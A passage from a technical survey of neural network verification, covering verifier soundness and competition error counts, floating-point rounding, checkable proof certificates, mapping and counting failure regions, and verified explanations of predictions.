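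The competition has trouble catching such errors because it treats a property as true unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. SoundnessBench includes planted counterexamples to help catch them, but a tool that wrongly reports "holds" is still not penalized if no tool finds the planted one. Alpha-beta-CROWN found violations in 45 of the 60 queries, but its developers also proposed the benchmark, so another team's success would have been stronger evidence that verifiers can find such violations. Ladner and colleagues say that the organizers will explore using known answers as the ground truth.

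These are the incorrect results that the organizers counted in the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools had none. The count includes missing counterexamples as well as false claims, so NeuralSAT's 94 may not all be false proofs. Agate's total is high partly because of the bug in the code that writes its counterexamples.

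A low count of incorrect results is only weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox had two, although its developer calls its sampling-based "holds" answers unsound. The organizers accepted 204 of those answers. All of them may be correct, or some may be wrong, with violations that the other tools also missed.

ACT includes a simple test of its bounds that doesn't depend on other tools. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the bounds ACT computed. In the example network, h1 is 1 at the point (1, 0), so an upper bound of 0.9 on h1 would expose a bug. Passing the test does not prove that the bounds are right.

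### Rounding in the deployed network

A verifier can be free of bugs and still be wrong about how a network behaves when it runs on a computer. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a function on exact numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs a particular computer produces. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain kinds of computer arithmetic. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected it in every case.

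Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network still rounds. Rounding every interval outwards is not enough either, because it only covers adding a neuron's inputs in one particular order, and another order can give a result outside the interval. On some hardware the order changes from run to run, so a single input can have several possible outputs. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

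Bound propagation is practically sound if the computer always performs operations in the same order and the verifier matches that order, precision and rounding exactly. The proof then applies only to one machine and one version of the software.

The risk is greatest when the network comes from someone who might have tampered with it, since Szász and colleagues had to design their networks to exploit rounding. In an ordinary small network, rounding matters mainly when a property barely holds. Property A holds with a margin of 0.5, which is millions of times larger than the rounding errors in the example network.

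Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. This catches errors that the idealized function hides. SoftSign, which computes x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a case in which it does on a computer with 32-bit numbers:

| x | 1 + x after rounding | SoftSign |
|---|---|---|
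| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

In the second row, 1 + x should be 16.00000286, but the available numbers are further apart above 16 than below it, so the denominator rounds up and the result falls.

The same paper tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the pieces and an incorrect one on 3 percent, so about one definite verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying code for mathematical functions they did not fully support made little difference. For now, code-level verification is realistic only for single functions and layers.

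### Recording a proof that others can check

Verifiers are complex programs tuned for speed, and proving such a program correct is usually infeasible, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains. A verifier can instead produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check, so users need to trust only the checker.

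*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this to Marabou, a verifier that combines case splits with linear programming. The certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a split, and each leaf records which linear constraints to combine, and with what multipliers, to reach a contradiction. A certificate for property A could have three leaves:

| Case | Recorded steps | Result |
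|---|---|---|
| h1 off | y = h2, and h2 ≤ 2 because x1 − x2 ≤ 2 | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | y = x1 + x2; add x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | y = 2·x1; multiply x1 ≤ 1 by 2 | y ≤ 2 |

Each result contradicts the assumption that some input gives y above 2.5. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case, multiplies and adds the constraints at each leaf, and verifies any learned facts, such as h2 ≤ 2. It doesn't have to search, and because it needs no division, rounding is less of a problem.

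If a leaf fails the check, the user gets a warning. The property may still be true, because rounding errors can make the proof of a correct verdict invalid. Another proof-producing solver can then try the failed leaf, and its proof can replace the faulty part of the tree.

The main drawback of checkable proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. At only ten bytes per leaf, a certificate for the 20-copy query, with its 3.5 billion leaves, would take up 35 GB.

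Many recorded facts are unnecessary. While working on property A, a verifier might also learn that h1 ≤ ½·z1 + 1, which none of the three leaves uses. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove such facts and then look for other dependencies the proof doesn't need. Their best algorithm made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, while adding 7 to 20 percent to verification time. This makes certificates more practical but doesn't stop their growth. If every additional split doubles the proof, an 82 percent reduction offsets only two or three splits.

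Verifiers based on bound propagation could record similar evidence. A checker could take the final slopes and multipliers from alpha-CROWN or beta-CROWN and recompute each bound once, without repeating the search for those values. It would still have to do a full bound calculation for every leaf, which is more work than adding up a few constraints.

Marabou's checker is part of Marabou itself, which makes it less independent than a separate program. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* recommends functional programming languages, in which developers can write a precise checker and formally prove it sound. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal of the competition. Such proofs would remove much of the uncertainty about undetected errors, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would still not account for rounding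 in the deployed network.

### Whether a proof explains why a property holds

A certificate can convince a reader that a property holds without explaining why. The three-leaf proof of A is easy to follow, but a proof with a million leaves consists of a million small calculations about neurons that have no known meaning. Minimizing a proof doesn't necessarily make it clearer, because minimization removes unnecessary parts but keeps the verifier's line of argument.

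The bounds h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 explain A better, because changing x2 raises one bound by as much as it lowers the other. A verifier that splits on h1 and h2 does not search for this argument, because the three cases already prove the property.

A certificate can still show which assumptions the proof needs. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the constraints that already contradict each other. The proof of A uses x1 ≤ 1 and both limits on x2, but not x1 ≥ −1, so the property also holds for every x1 below −1, outside the range the user specified.

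For a fully connected image classifier, the core would probably reveal much less. Each neuron in the first layer adds up all the pixels, so its bound usually depends on the limits of every pixel. The core then includes nearly the whole input set and doesn't show which parts of the image matter.

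## Describing the whole region where a property fails

When a property fails, the most complete description of the failure is the failure region, the set of all inputs that violate the property. This region is the preimage of the violating outputs, meaning the set of inputs that the network maps to those outputs.

People may want to know four things about a failure region:

- An exact description specifies precisely which inputs violate the property.
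- An approximation is simpler. An inner approximation contains only violations but may miss some, while an outer approximation contains every violation but may include safe inputs.
- The volume is the share of the input set that violates the property, also known as the violation rate.
- The number of separate parts shows whether the violations are all connected.

### The failure region of property B

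Property B claims that y is at most 1.5 on the square. The output is linear within each activation pattern, so the violations in each pattern form a polygon:

| ReLUs on | Where B fails | Corners | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | x1 > 0.75 and \|x2\| ≤ x1 | (0.75, −0.75), (1, −1), (1, 1), (0.75, 0.75) | 0.4375 |
| only h1 | x1 + x2 > 1.5 and x2 > x1 | (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1) | 0.0625 |
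| only h2 | x1 − x2 > 1.5 and −x2 > x1 | (0.5, −1), (0.75, −0.75), (1, −1) | 0.0625 |

With both ReLUs off, y is 0 and B holds. The three areas add up to 0.5625. Since the square has an area of 4, the violation rate is 9/64, or 14.1 percent.

Two simple rules give most of this information. Every input with x1 above 0.75 violates B, because y is at least 2·x1. This inner approximation covers 8/9 of the failure region. Every input with x1 at most 0.5 is safe, because y is at most x1 + 1. The strip where x1 is above 0.5 is therefore an outer approximation, with 16/9 of the region's area. So the violation rate is between 12.5 and 25 percent. An engineer would probably find these rules easier to use than the polygons.

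The three polygons share edges, so the failure region has one part. If the input set stopped at x1 = 0.7, B would fail in two separate triangles, one near each right-hand corner, and a single witness would reveal only one of them. Two violations belong to the same part if an inner approximation connects them, and to different parts if an outer approximation has a gap between them. The methods below return sets or percentages, so users have to work out the number of parts themselves.

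### Exact regions from star sets

The verifier NNV, which can construct the complete set of counterexamples, represents sets of values as star sets. In the simplest case, a star set stores each neuron's value as a linear function of the inputs, along with linear inequalities that define which inputs it covers. The exact method has four steps:

1. Start with one star that covers the whole input set.
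2. At each linear layer, combine the stored functions. This causes no error.
3. At each unstable ReLU, split the star in two. One half adds the inequality z ≥ 0 and keeps the neuron's function, and the other adds z ≤ 0 and replaces the function with zero.
4. At the output, add the inequality that describes a violation, and discard any star whose inequalities now contradict each other.

For property B, the first star splits into two at h1 and then four at h2, which are the four triangles. Adding the constraint y > 1.5 eliminates the left triangle and cuts the other three down to the polygons in the table.

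The number of stars can be as large as the number of activation patterns that occur in the input set, so the work can grow as it does for the enumeration in the first section. This method also can't stop at the first violation, as a yes-or-no verifier can. Ladner and colleagues write that in the competition, NNV tries looser methods first and uses exact analysis only where possible.

### Enclosing the region from outside

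*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, which computes outer approximations of the set of inputs that violate a property. For a given direction in the input space, such as x1, it finds a lower bound on x1 over all violations. Each direction gives one inequality that every violation satisfies, and the outer approximation is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities.

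INVPROP gets these limits by adding a multiple γ of the output condition, much as beta-CROWN adds multiples of split constraints. For every violation of B, 1.5 − y is negative, so for any γ ≥ 0:

x1 ≥ x1 + γ·(1.5 − y)

CROWN's bound y ≤ x1 + 2 makes the right-hand side at least (1 − γ)·x1 − 0.5·γ. With γ = 1, this lower bound is −0.5, so every violation has x1 ≥ −0.5. INVPROP searches for good values of γ and the ReLU slopes by gradient ascent, without a linear programming solver.

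One round is rarely enough. Once x1 is known to be at least −0.5, the hidden neurons have narrower ranges, which tighten the bound on y and raise the lower limit on x1. In the example, successive rounds raise this limit to −0.19, 0.01 and 0.13, toward 1/3. Because INVPROP also uses the output condition to tighten the limits of hidden layers, it has to go over all the layers repeatedly. On one control problem, this repetition reduced the enclosure's volume by four orders of magnitude.

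No single convex enclosure of B's failure region can be tighter than x1 ≥ 0.5. The region reaches the points (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and a convex set that contains both also contains the line segment between them. For a tighter enclosure, the verifier has to split the query and enclose the violations in each case separately.

Such enclosures can be used to analyze controllers. If a network steers an object, the positions and speeds from which it will hit an obstacle one step later form a preimage of the obstacle. Repeating the calculation gives the states to avoid two or more steps ahead. For a system with two state variables, Kotha and colleagues report enclosures 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work, computed 2.5 times as fast. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the enclosures were 257 times tighter. Much of this improvement may reflect how loose the earlier enclosures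 were, and the factors don't measure how closely INVPROP's enclosures fit the true regions.

If an enclosure shrinks to nothing, the property holds. Clipping proved property A this way. CORA similarly encloses possible violations repeatedly, using zonotopes, convex shapes with pairs of parallel sides, to bound the network's outputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN now includes INVPROP, which helped verify robustness for a model with 167,000 neurons. A proof only requires the enclosure to vanish, so this result isn't evidence that INVPROP can map failures in such a model. If part of the enclosure remains, it may contain no violations.

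### Filling the region from inside

*PREMAP* (2024) introduced a tool of the same name that computes both inner and outer approximations. It uses branch and bound, but a usual verifier concentrates on the worst point, while PREMAP tries to minimise the difference in volume between its approximation and the true region. For an inner approximation of B's failure region, it would proceed as follows:

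1. Compute a linear lower bound on y. Wherever this bound is above 1.5, B certainly fails.
2. Draw random inputs and adjust the ReLU slopes so that the bound covers as many of the violations among them as possible.
3. Use the samples to estimate how much of the failure region is covered, and stop if this reaches a target.
4. Otherwise, take the case with the most uncovered volume, split it in two, usually on an unstable ReLU when there are many inputs, and repeat.

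The choice of slopes strongly affects how much of the failure region the bound covers. With slopes of 1 for h1 and 0 for h2, the bound is y ≥ x1 + x2, which covers only 2/9 of the region. With both slopes at 1, the bound is y ≥ 2·x1, which gives the rule "x1 above 0.75" and covers 8/9 without any split. Splitting on h1 raises the coverage to 17/18, and splitting the "h1 on" case on h2 makes the description exact. The result is a list of non-overlapping polytopes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of polygons.

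Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, describe a faster successor, PREMAP2. The original drew one set of samples at the start, so each split left fewer of them in each case. PREMAP2 draws more when a case runs low. It also chooses the neurons whose relaxation causes the most error, and skips the expensive optimization for cases that the samples suggest cannot improve the result. Tests on five small controllers mapped the states in which each controller takes a chosen action, such as firing a lunar lander's main engine. The table gives the share of the region that the inner approximation covered, with a limit of ten minutes:

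| Controller | PREMAP | Time | PREMAP2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 91.5% | 0.9 s | 100% | 0.2 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 90.5% | 3.9 s | 96.4% | 0.8 s |
| Lunar lander | 48.8% | 600 s | 75.0% | 30 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 26.6% | 600 s | 77.6% | 21 s |
| Joining a flight formation | 0.0% | 600 s | 46.5% | 596 s |

The target was 90 percent for the first two controllers and 75 percent for the others. The comparison somewhat understates the original tool's performance, because both versions had to split on ReLUs, and splitting inputs may suit the last two controllers better. Outer approximations were easier to find. For the flight formation, PREMAP2 took about 2 seconds to find one at most 25 percent larger than the estimated true region.

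Bound propagation proves that every input in the polytopes of an inner approximation belongs to the region, but these coverage percentages are estimates from random samples. With 2,000 samples per case, the 90 percent confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

### From controllers to images

PREMAP2 can also handle changes to a small part of an image. Björklund and colleagues let a rectangular patch on a photograph of a traffic sign take any colours, as a sticker might, and mapped the colourings for which the network still gave the correct label. The patches measured from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, so between 27 and 108 colour values could vary. The convolutional network had 28,800 ReLUs in its first layer, but even the largest patch could affect only about 2,000 of them.

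PREMAP2 covered 90 percent of the region within ten minutes on 68 percent of the harder queries for this network, compared with 30 percent for the original PREMAP and 5 percent for a tool that splits only the inputs. This confirms that splitting inputs becomes impractical as their number grows.

Proving that most of the safe patches are safe may do little to narrow down the dangerous ones. Suppose 99 percent of all patches are safe. If a verifier proves the safety of 90 percent of those, 10.9 percent of all patches remain undecided, although only 1 percent fool the network. To locate the failures, someone would have to map the incorrect outputs directly, with a separate run for each wrong label.

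### Counting violations

Sometimes only the violation rate matters. *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, the paper that names the task of counting violating inputs, makes the inputs countable by rounding them to a fixed number of decimal places. Its exact algorithm uses a verifier to check whether any input in a box violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. The whole box is safe if no input violates the property, and the whole box fails if none satisfies it. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the box and repeats the checks on each half.

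*The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP problems, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest of these. In the second section's translation from 3-SAT formulas to networks, each choice of true and false values that satisfies the formula becomes exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs counts the solutions. The clause "p or q or not r", for example, has seven solutions and therefore seven violating inputs.

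Counting violations is harder than finding one. One violating input proves that a formula has a solution, but no similarly short proof is known for the claim that it has exactly a million solutions. Counting can also be hard even when finding a solution is easy. If every clause has only two variables, a computer can find a solution in polynomial time, but counting the solutions is #P-complete. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that counting therefore makes it even harder to handle large networks.

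Much of the work comes from the boundary of the failure region. For property B, cutting the square at x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 0.75 settles everything except the strip in between. Cutting that strip at x2 = −0.75 and x2 = 0.75 settles all but two small squares, which the slanted edges of the failure region cross. This puts the violation rate between 12.5 and 15.6 percent. Each time the sides of the undecided squares are halved, the undecided area halves but their number doubles.

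The number of boxes grows much faster in higher dimensions. If a boundary slants through all d inputs, halving the undecided volume takes about 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many boxes, or 16 times as many for five inputs and 512 times for ten. The experiments are consistent with this. Exact counting took between three and four hours with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, and did not finish in 24 hours with five inputs.

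### Sampling with a guarantee

CountingProVe, from the same paper, estimates the violation rate with a known probability of error. It repeats this procedure:

1. Sample some violating inputs and cut the box so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Choose one side at random and discard the other.
3. Continue until the remaining box is small enough for a quick exact count.
4. Scale the count up to the whole box, doubling it once for each discarded side, and then reduce it slightly.

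Each violation survives a cut with probability one half, so the doubling makes the estimate right on average, even if the cuts were uneven. Dividing the estimate by 2^β brings its average below the true rate. Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its average, so a single run then overestimates the rate with probability at most 2^−β. Taking the lowest of t runs reduces this bound to 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the lower limit is wrong with a probability below 0.8 percent. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper limit on the violation rate.

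The ACAS Xu tests checked the property from the first section, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored option. For one network, CountingProVe placed the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 percent after four hours. This is far more informative than a single counterexample. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proposes counting partly as a way to choose the safest network, but the intervals for the five networks it lists all overlap, so they don't show which one is safest.

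Plain random sampling would have worked better here. If about 3 percent of inputs violate the property, 100,000 random inputs give a 99 percent confidence interval about 0.3 percentage points wide. Running such a small network that many times takes seconds and requires no verifier. The results show that the violations fill a substantial part of the input set, but they don't justify using a verifier to measure the size of that part.

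### Bounds on probability that are certain

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute lower and upper limits on the probability that an input violates the property. These limits are certain to be correct, apart from rounding errors. The algorithm divides the inputs into boxes and bounds the network's output on each. The lower limit is the total probability of the boxes that certainly fail, and the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes that are certainly safe. The algorithm then splits the undecided boxes with the highest probability and repeats. Stopping it early still gives valid limits.

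The algorithm is much faster than exact counting because it doesn't have to resolve the boundary exactly. On an ACAS Xu robustness task, it took 21 seconds on average on a desktop computer without a GPU, while an earlier tool took 33 minutes on more powerful hardware. Boetius and colleagues also built a benchmark about fairness in predicting income to find the algorithm's limits. The benchmark has eight queries with between one and eight inputs, and the algorithm solved seven of them within an hour.

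The methods have worked at very different scales:

| Method | Result | Inputs that vary | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | exact violation rate | 2 | 64 ReLUs | 3 to 4 hours |
| CountingProVe | interval that is probably right | 5 | 300 ReLUs (ACAS Xu) | 4 hours |
| CountingProVe | interval that is probably right | 10 | 64 ReLUs | 5 hours |
| Boetius and colleagues | interval that is certainly right | 1 to 8 | 10 to 10,000 ReLUs | under an hour for 7 of 8 |
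| INVPROP | convex outer approximation | 2 | 400 ReLUs | 12 seconds |
| PREMAP2 | inner or outer approximation | 27 to 108 | over 28,800 ReLUs | limit of 10 minutes |

Box-based methods are limited more by the number of varying inputs than by the number of neurons. PREMAP2 handles the most varying inputs because it splits ReLUs instead of inputs. However, it varies only small patches and aims to cover only 90 percent of the region.

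### Thousands of inputs

Even a network with 40 inputs can have a failure region too complex to write down exactly. If we again sum the outputs of k copies of the example network, the claim that the total is at most 2k − 0.5 is false. For one copy, this claim is property B. In a violation, each copy can be in any of the three triangles where its output can reach 2, so the failure region extends over 3ᵏ activation patterns. With 20 copies, and therefore 40 inputs, describing the region with one polytope per pattern takes about 3.5 billion polytopes.

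A simple rule can still cover most of a failure region that is impractical to describe exactly. Each copy's output is at least twice its first input, so the claim fails whenever the first inputs add up to more than k − 0.25. This inequality covers about 79 percent of the failure region for 20 copies, and more than 77 percent for any number of copies. A trained network's failure region is not guaranteed to have such a rule.

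Finding that rule automatically is harder. The failure region for 20 copies takes up only about one part in 2 × 10³⁶ of the input set, so PREMAP's initial random samples would almost certainly contain no violations, and it would have nothing to fit its bound to.

A gradient attack on this network fails only if at least one of the 20 copies starts in its left triangle. About one random start in 315 avoids this and leads to a violation, so an attacker would have little trouble finding one. A tiny violation rate is therefore reassuring about random errors but gives almost no information about deliberate attacks. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, volume is as poor a measure of failures as it is of partial coverage.

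### Which inputs are likely

The paper on counting treats the violation rate as the probability of a violation, which is right only if all inputs in the set are equally likely. Property B fails on 14.1 percent of the square, but the network never violates it if x1 never exceeds 0.5 in practice, and always violates it if x1 is always above 0.75. For ACAS Xu, the assumption would mean that every permitted combination of distance, angles and speeds is equally common. Real encounters between aircraft probably don't follow that pattern, so a rate of 2 to 5 percent is not the chance that the network violates the property in an encounter.

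The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues accepts other distributions, as long as a computer can calculate the probability of any box. These include distributions in which the variables are independent, and Bayesian networks, which describe how variables such as age and education depend on each other. PREMAP2 instead weights each random sample. In one test on a dark photograph, it gave less weight to patches brighter than the rest of the image, because an ordinary sticker would be equally dark.

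Weighted estimates are less reliable when a few samples carry most of the weight. Björklund and colleagues tested whether a small network predicts a high income equally often for women and men. Their weighted samples were as informative as an equally weighted set 4 to 7 percent the size. The estimated share of high-income predictions was between 51.1 and 53.2 percent for women and between 66.9 and 68.5 percent for men.

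The paper concludes that the network violates the fairness threshold, but the evidence does not fully support this. For a smaller network, the paper permits a difference of up to 15 percentage points. The estimates for this network allow a difference between 13.7 and 17.4 points, so it may meet that limit. Another common rule requires the women's share to be at least 80 percent of the men's. The network just fails this rule, since the estimates allow a ratio of at most 79.5 percent, but the upper estimate for women varied by about 3 percentage points between runs.

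## Explaining a failure by inputs, neurons and concepts

A map of the failure region shows where a property fails, but not which factors produce the failure. For property B, the rule "x1 above 0.75" partly shows both, because the network has only two inputs and the region has a simple shape. An image classifier has thousands of inputs and may have no such rule, so researchers try to explain individual outcomes in terms of inputs, neurons or the concepts that people use.

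### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of input features, such as pixels, whose values guarantee the network's outcome whatever values the other features take. The reason is minimal if removing any feature from the set would break this guarantee.

At the witness (1, 0), the outcome to explain is the violation of property B, the claim that y is at most 1.5:

| Fixed | Possible values of y | Forces a violation? |
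|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 to 2 | no |
| x2 = 0 | 0 to 2 | no |
| x1 = 1 | 2 | yes |

The minimal sufficient reason is therefore x1 = 1. This is more informative than the witness because it proves that B fails along the entire right edge of the square. At the witness (0.6, 0.95), where y = 1.55, neither input is sufficient by itself, so the reason is the whole input, which adds little to the witness.

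Most tools let the other features change by at most a chosen distance ε, and the minimal reason depends on ε. B fails at every point less than 0.25 from (1, 0) in each coordinate, so with ε = 0.2 the minimal reason is empty. With ε = 0.3, y can fall to 1.4, and x1 becomes the reason again.

A minimal reason can be larger than the smallest one. Suppose an alarm sounds if x1 is high, or if x2 and x3 are both high, and all three are high. Then "x1 is high" and "x2 and x3 are high" are both minimal reasons, although the first uses one feature and the second uses two.

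### One verifier check per pixel

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, describe a tool that finds minimal reasons for a network's predictions. It works on wrong predictions as well as right ones, so a developer can run it on a misclassified image:

1. Rank the pixels by how much changing each one alone affects the network's confidence, and start with the least influential.
2. Let the next pixel vary by up to ε, together with all pixels already marked irrelevant, and hold the rest fixed. Ask a verifier whether the label can change.
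3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, mark the pixel as irrelevant. Otherwise, add it to the explanation.
4. Repeat until every pixel has had its turn.

For the witness (1, 0), with ε large enough to cover the square, this takes two checks. Freeing x2 leaves y at 2, so x2 is irrelevant. Freeing x1 as well allows the point (0, 0), where B holds, so x1 stays in the explanation. VeriX keeps such points as counterfactuals, examples of how changing a feature can change the outcome. This takes no extra computation, because the verifier has already found them.

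The explanations can include blank parts of a picture. For a handwritten 2, VeriX selected some of the white pixels that form the digit and also black background pixels, because the network might classify the image as a 0 or a 3 if those background pixels were white.

With a complete verifier and ε at 3 percent, a single check took at most a few seconds on average, but an explanation could take hours:

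| Images | Type of network | One check | One explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | fully connected | 0.013 s | 161 s |
| MNIST digits | convolutional | 0.48 s | 4,957 s |
| Taxiway pictures | convolutional | 2.6 s | 8,815 s |
| Traffic signs | convolutional | 1.6 s | 12,935 s |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each pixel may require a separate query for each of the nine other labels. The network for taxiway pictures estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line, so there are no other labels to rule out.

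*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, a tool that makes the search faster. VeriX+ first tests whether half of the pixels are irrelevant together, and divides the group further only if the test fails. It checks the most likely rival label first, because a check ends as soon as one rival succeeds. It also ranks pixels using guaranteed bounds on the predicted label's score, which makes the explanations smaller. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, the average time fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds, and the average explanation shrank from 569 to 356 of the 1,024 pixels.

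Testing in groups helps most when many consecutive pixels in the ranking are irrelevant. If every pixel belongs in the explanation, group testing takes more checks than testing them one by one.

### Explanations of mistakes are longer

Wrong predictions, the ones a developer most needs to understand, had much longer explanations. Wu and colleagues compared them on a fully connected MNIST network, using ordinary images and malicious ones, on which the network's accuracy fell from 94 to 24 percent. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation, out of 784:

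| Images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 177 | 399 |
| malicious | 466 | 562 |

A list of 399 pixels does little to explain what went wrong, but its length can help flag wrong predictions. A simple classifier using the explanation's length and the network's confidence distinguished right from wrong predictions with 82 percent accuracy on MNIST and 73 percent on traffic signs, where half of the collected samples were wrong. But computing an explanation for every prediction would take a lot of computation just to flag possible errors.

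Training the network against attacks also shortened the explanations. On ordinary images, their average size fell to 128 pixels for correct predictions and 311 for wrong ones.

### Explaining with a smaller network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation each check needs by replacing the network with a smaller one. The method merges neurons that behave similarly. To account for the lost detail, the smaller network outputs ranges instead of single numbers, and these ranges always contain the original network's output. A set of pixels that forces the label in the smaller network therefore also forces it in the original.

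A failed check on the smaller network does not prove that the original would fail too, so the method runs the counterexample through the original. If the label changes there as well, the pixel belongs in the explanation. If not, the counterexample is a false alarm, and the method restores some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 percent of the neurons and adds another 10 percent each time.

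The example network shows how merging loses information. With x1 fixed at 1, h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 2. A smaller network that keeps only these ranges allows y to be anything from 0 to 4, so it cannot show that x1 forces the violation. Restoring both neurons gives y = 2.

The tests used a digit classifier with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. These are the average times per explanation:

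| Images | Original network | With merged neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Both approaches lead to the same explanation given enough time. With a time limit, merging gives a smaller one because it processes more pixels. On traffic signs, its explanations averaged 231 pixels instead of 502. But even the faster method takes almost three hours per sign, so explaining 100 misclassified signs one after another would take about twelve days.

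Bassan and colleagues also report 36 seconds for the taxiway pictures, compared with the 8,815 seconds reported for VeriX. They didn't rerun VeriX, and the tools used different verifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from merging.

Faster methods often give wrong explanations. Anchors, a popular tool that samples changes to an image instead of proving anything, took about half a second on MNIST, but only 25 percent of its explanations there forced the label, and only 3 percent on CIFAR-10. In one VeriX experiment, replacing the background around an Anchors explanation of a "keep right" sign made the network classify the image as a "yield" sign with 99.92 percent confidence.

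An explanation can be proved correct without being useful to people. Researchers commonly assume that smaller explanations are easier to interpret, and Wu and colleagues leave testing whether people find them useful to future work. Bassan and colleagues measured how much of an explanation lies on the traffic sign itself, and found 93 percent for their method and 60 percent for Anchors. This suggests that the explanations highlight relevant parts of the image, but it doesn't show that a developer could use them to find a fault.

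### Explanations depend on the verifier

Using these methods to remedy the limits of verification is circular. An attack can find a violation in seconds, but explaining it takes hundreds of proofs, and each proof needs the verifier that doesn't scale. The first proofs are easier than the original query because only a few pixels vary, but the proofs get harder as the list of irrelevant pixels grows.

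An incomplete verifier is faster and still gives valid explanations, but they are longer. If the verifier returns "unknown" for a pixel, VeriX has to add that pixel to the explanation. For example, interval bounds cannot prove that fixing x1 is enough at (1, 0), so the explanation would also include x2. A reader would conclude that x2 matters, although it is included only because the bounds are loose.

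On MNIST, switching VeriX to an incomplete verifier increased the average explanation from 181 to 331 pixels. The switch also allowed VeriX to handle a traffic sign network with 106,416 ReLUs, taking 8,770 seconds per explanation.

Finding the smallest reason is harder still, because it involves checking whether some set of features fixes the network's output for all values of the other features. For general networks, this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, one level above NP, and known methods may need exponentially many verifier queries.

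### Networks that are easier to explain

Developers can avoid much of this work by choosing a simpler kind of network before training. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs, so no feature changes the effect of another.

Suppose such a model gives an input a score of 3.5, and its decision stays the same as long as the score is at least 0. If freeing x1, x2 and x3 can lower the score by at most 6, 2 and 1 respectively, freeing x2 and x3 together lowers it by at most 3. The decision doesn't change, so x1 alone is a sufficient reason. To find the smallest sufficient reason, a tool only has to sort the features by these losses and free them, starting with the smallest, as long as the total loss is at most 3.5.

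*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest reason this way. It first prepares each feature's small network, which is easier because that network has a single input. After that, the number of verifier queries it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

However, additive models cannot represent combinations of features, so Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied models that add up small networks with several inputs each. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, they proved that finding the smallest reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even with a fixed limit on the number of inputs per network. They propose two ways around this.

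One approach is to demand more of an explanation by letting each small network use different values for the free features. If h1 and h2 were two such networks and x1 were fixed at 1, h1 could use x2 = −1 while h2 used x2 = 1. Both would then output 0, so x1 would no longer count as a sufficient reason, although it is one. This is the same mistake as bounding the two neurons separately. Explanations under this stricter definition were smaller on average than those from both ordinary feature-by-feature searches on only four of the nine tabular datasets tested.

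The other way is to merge small networks that share features, directly or through other small networks, and treat each merged group as a unit. In the example, this keeps h1 and h2 together and correctly returns x1. The method works well only if the groups stay small. When Refaeli and colleagues trained models to keep them small, the method gave the smallest explanations on all nine datasets and was the fastest on seven. On a home-equity credit dataset, its explanations contained 21 percent of the features on average, compared with 55 and 62 percent for the two feature-by-feature searches.

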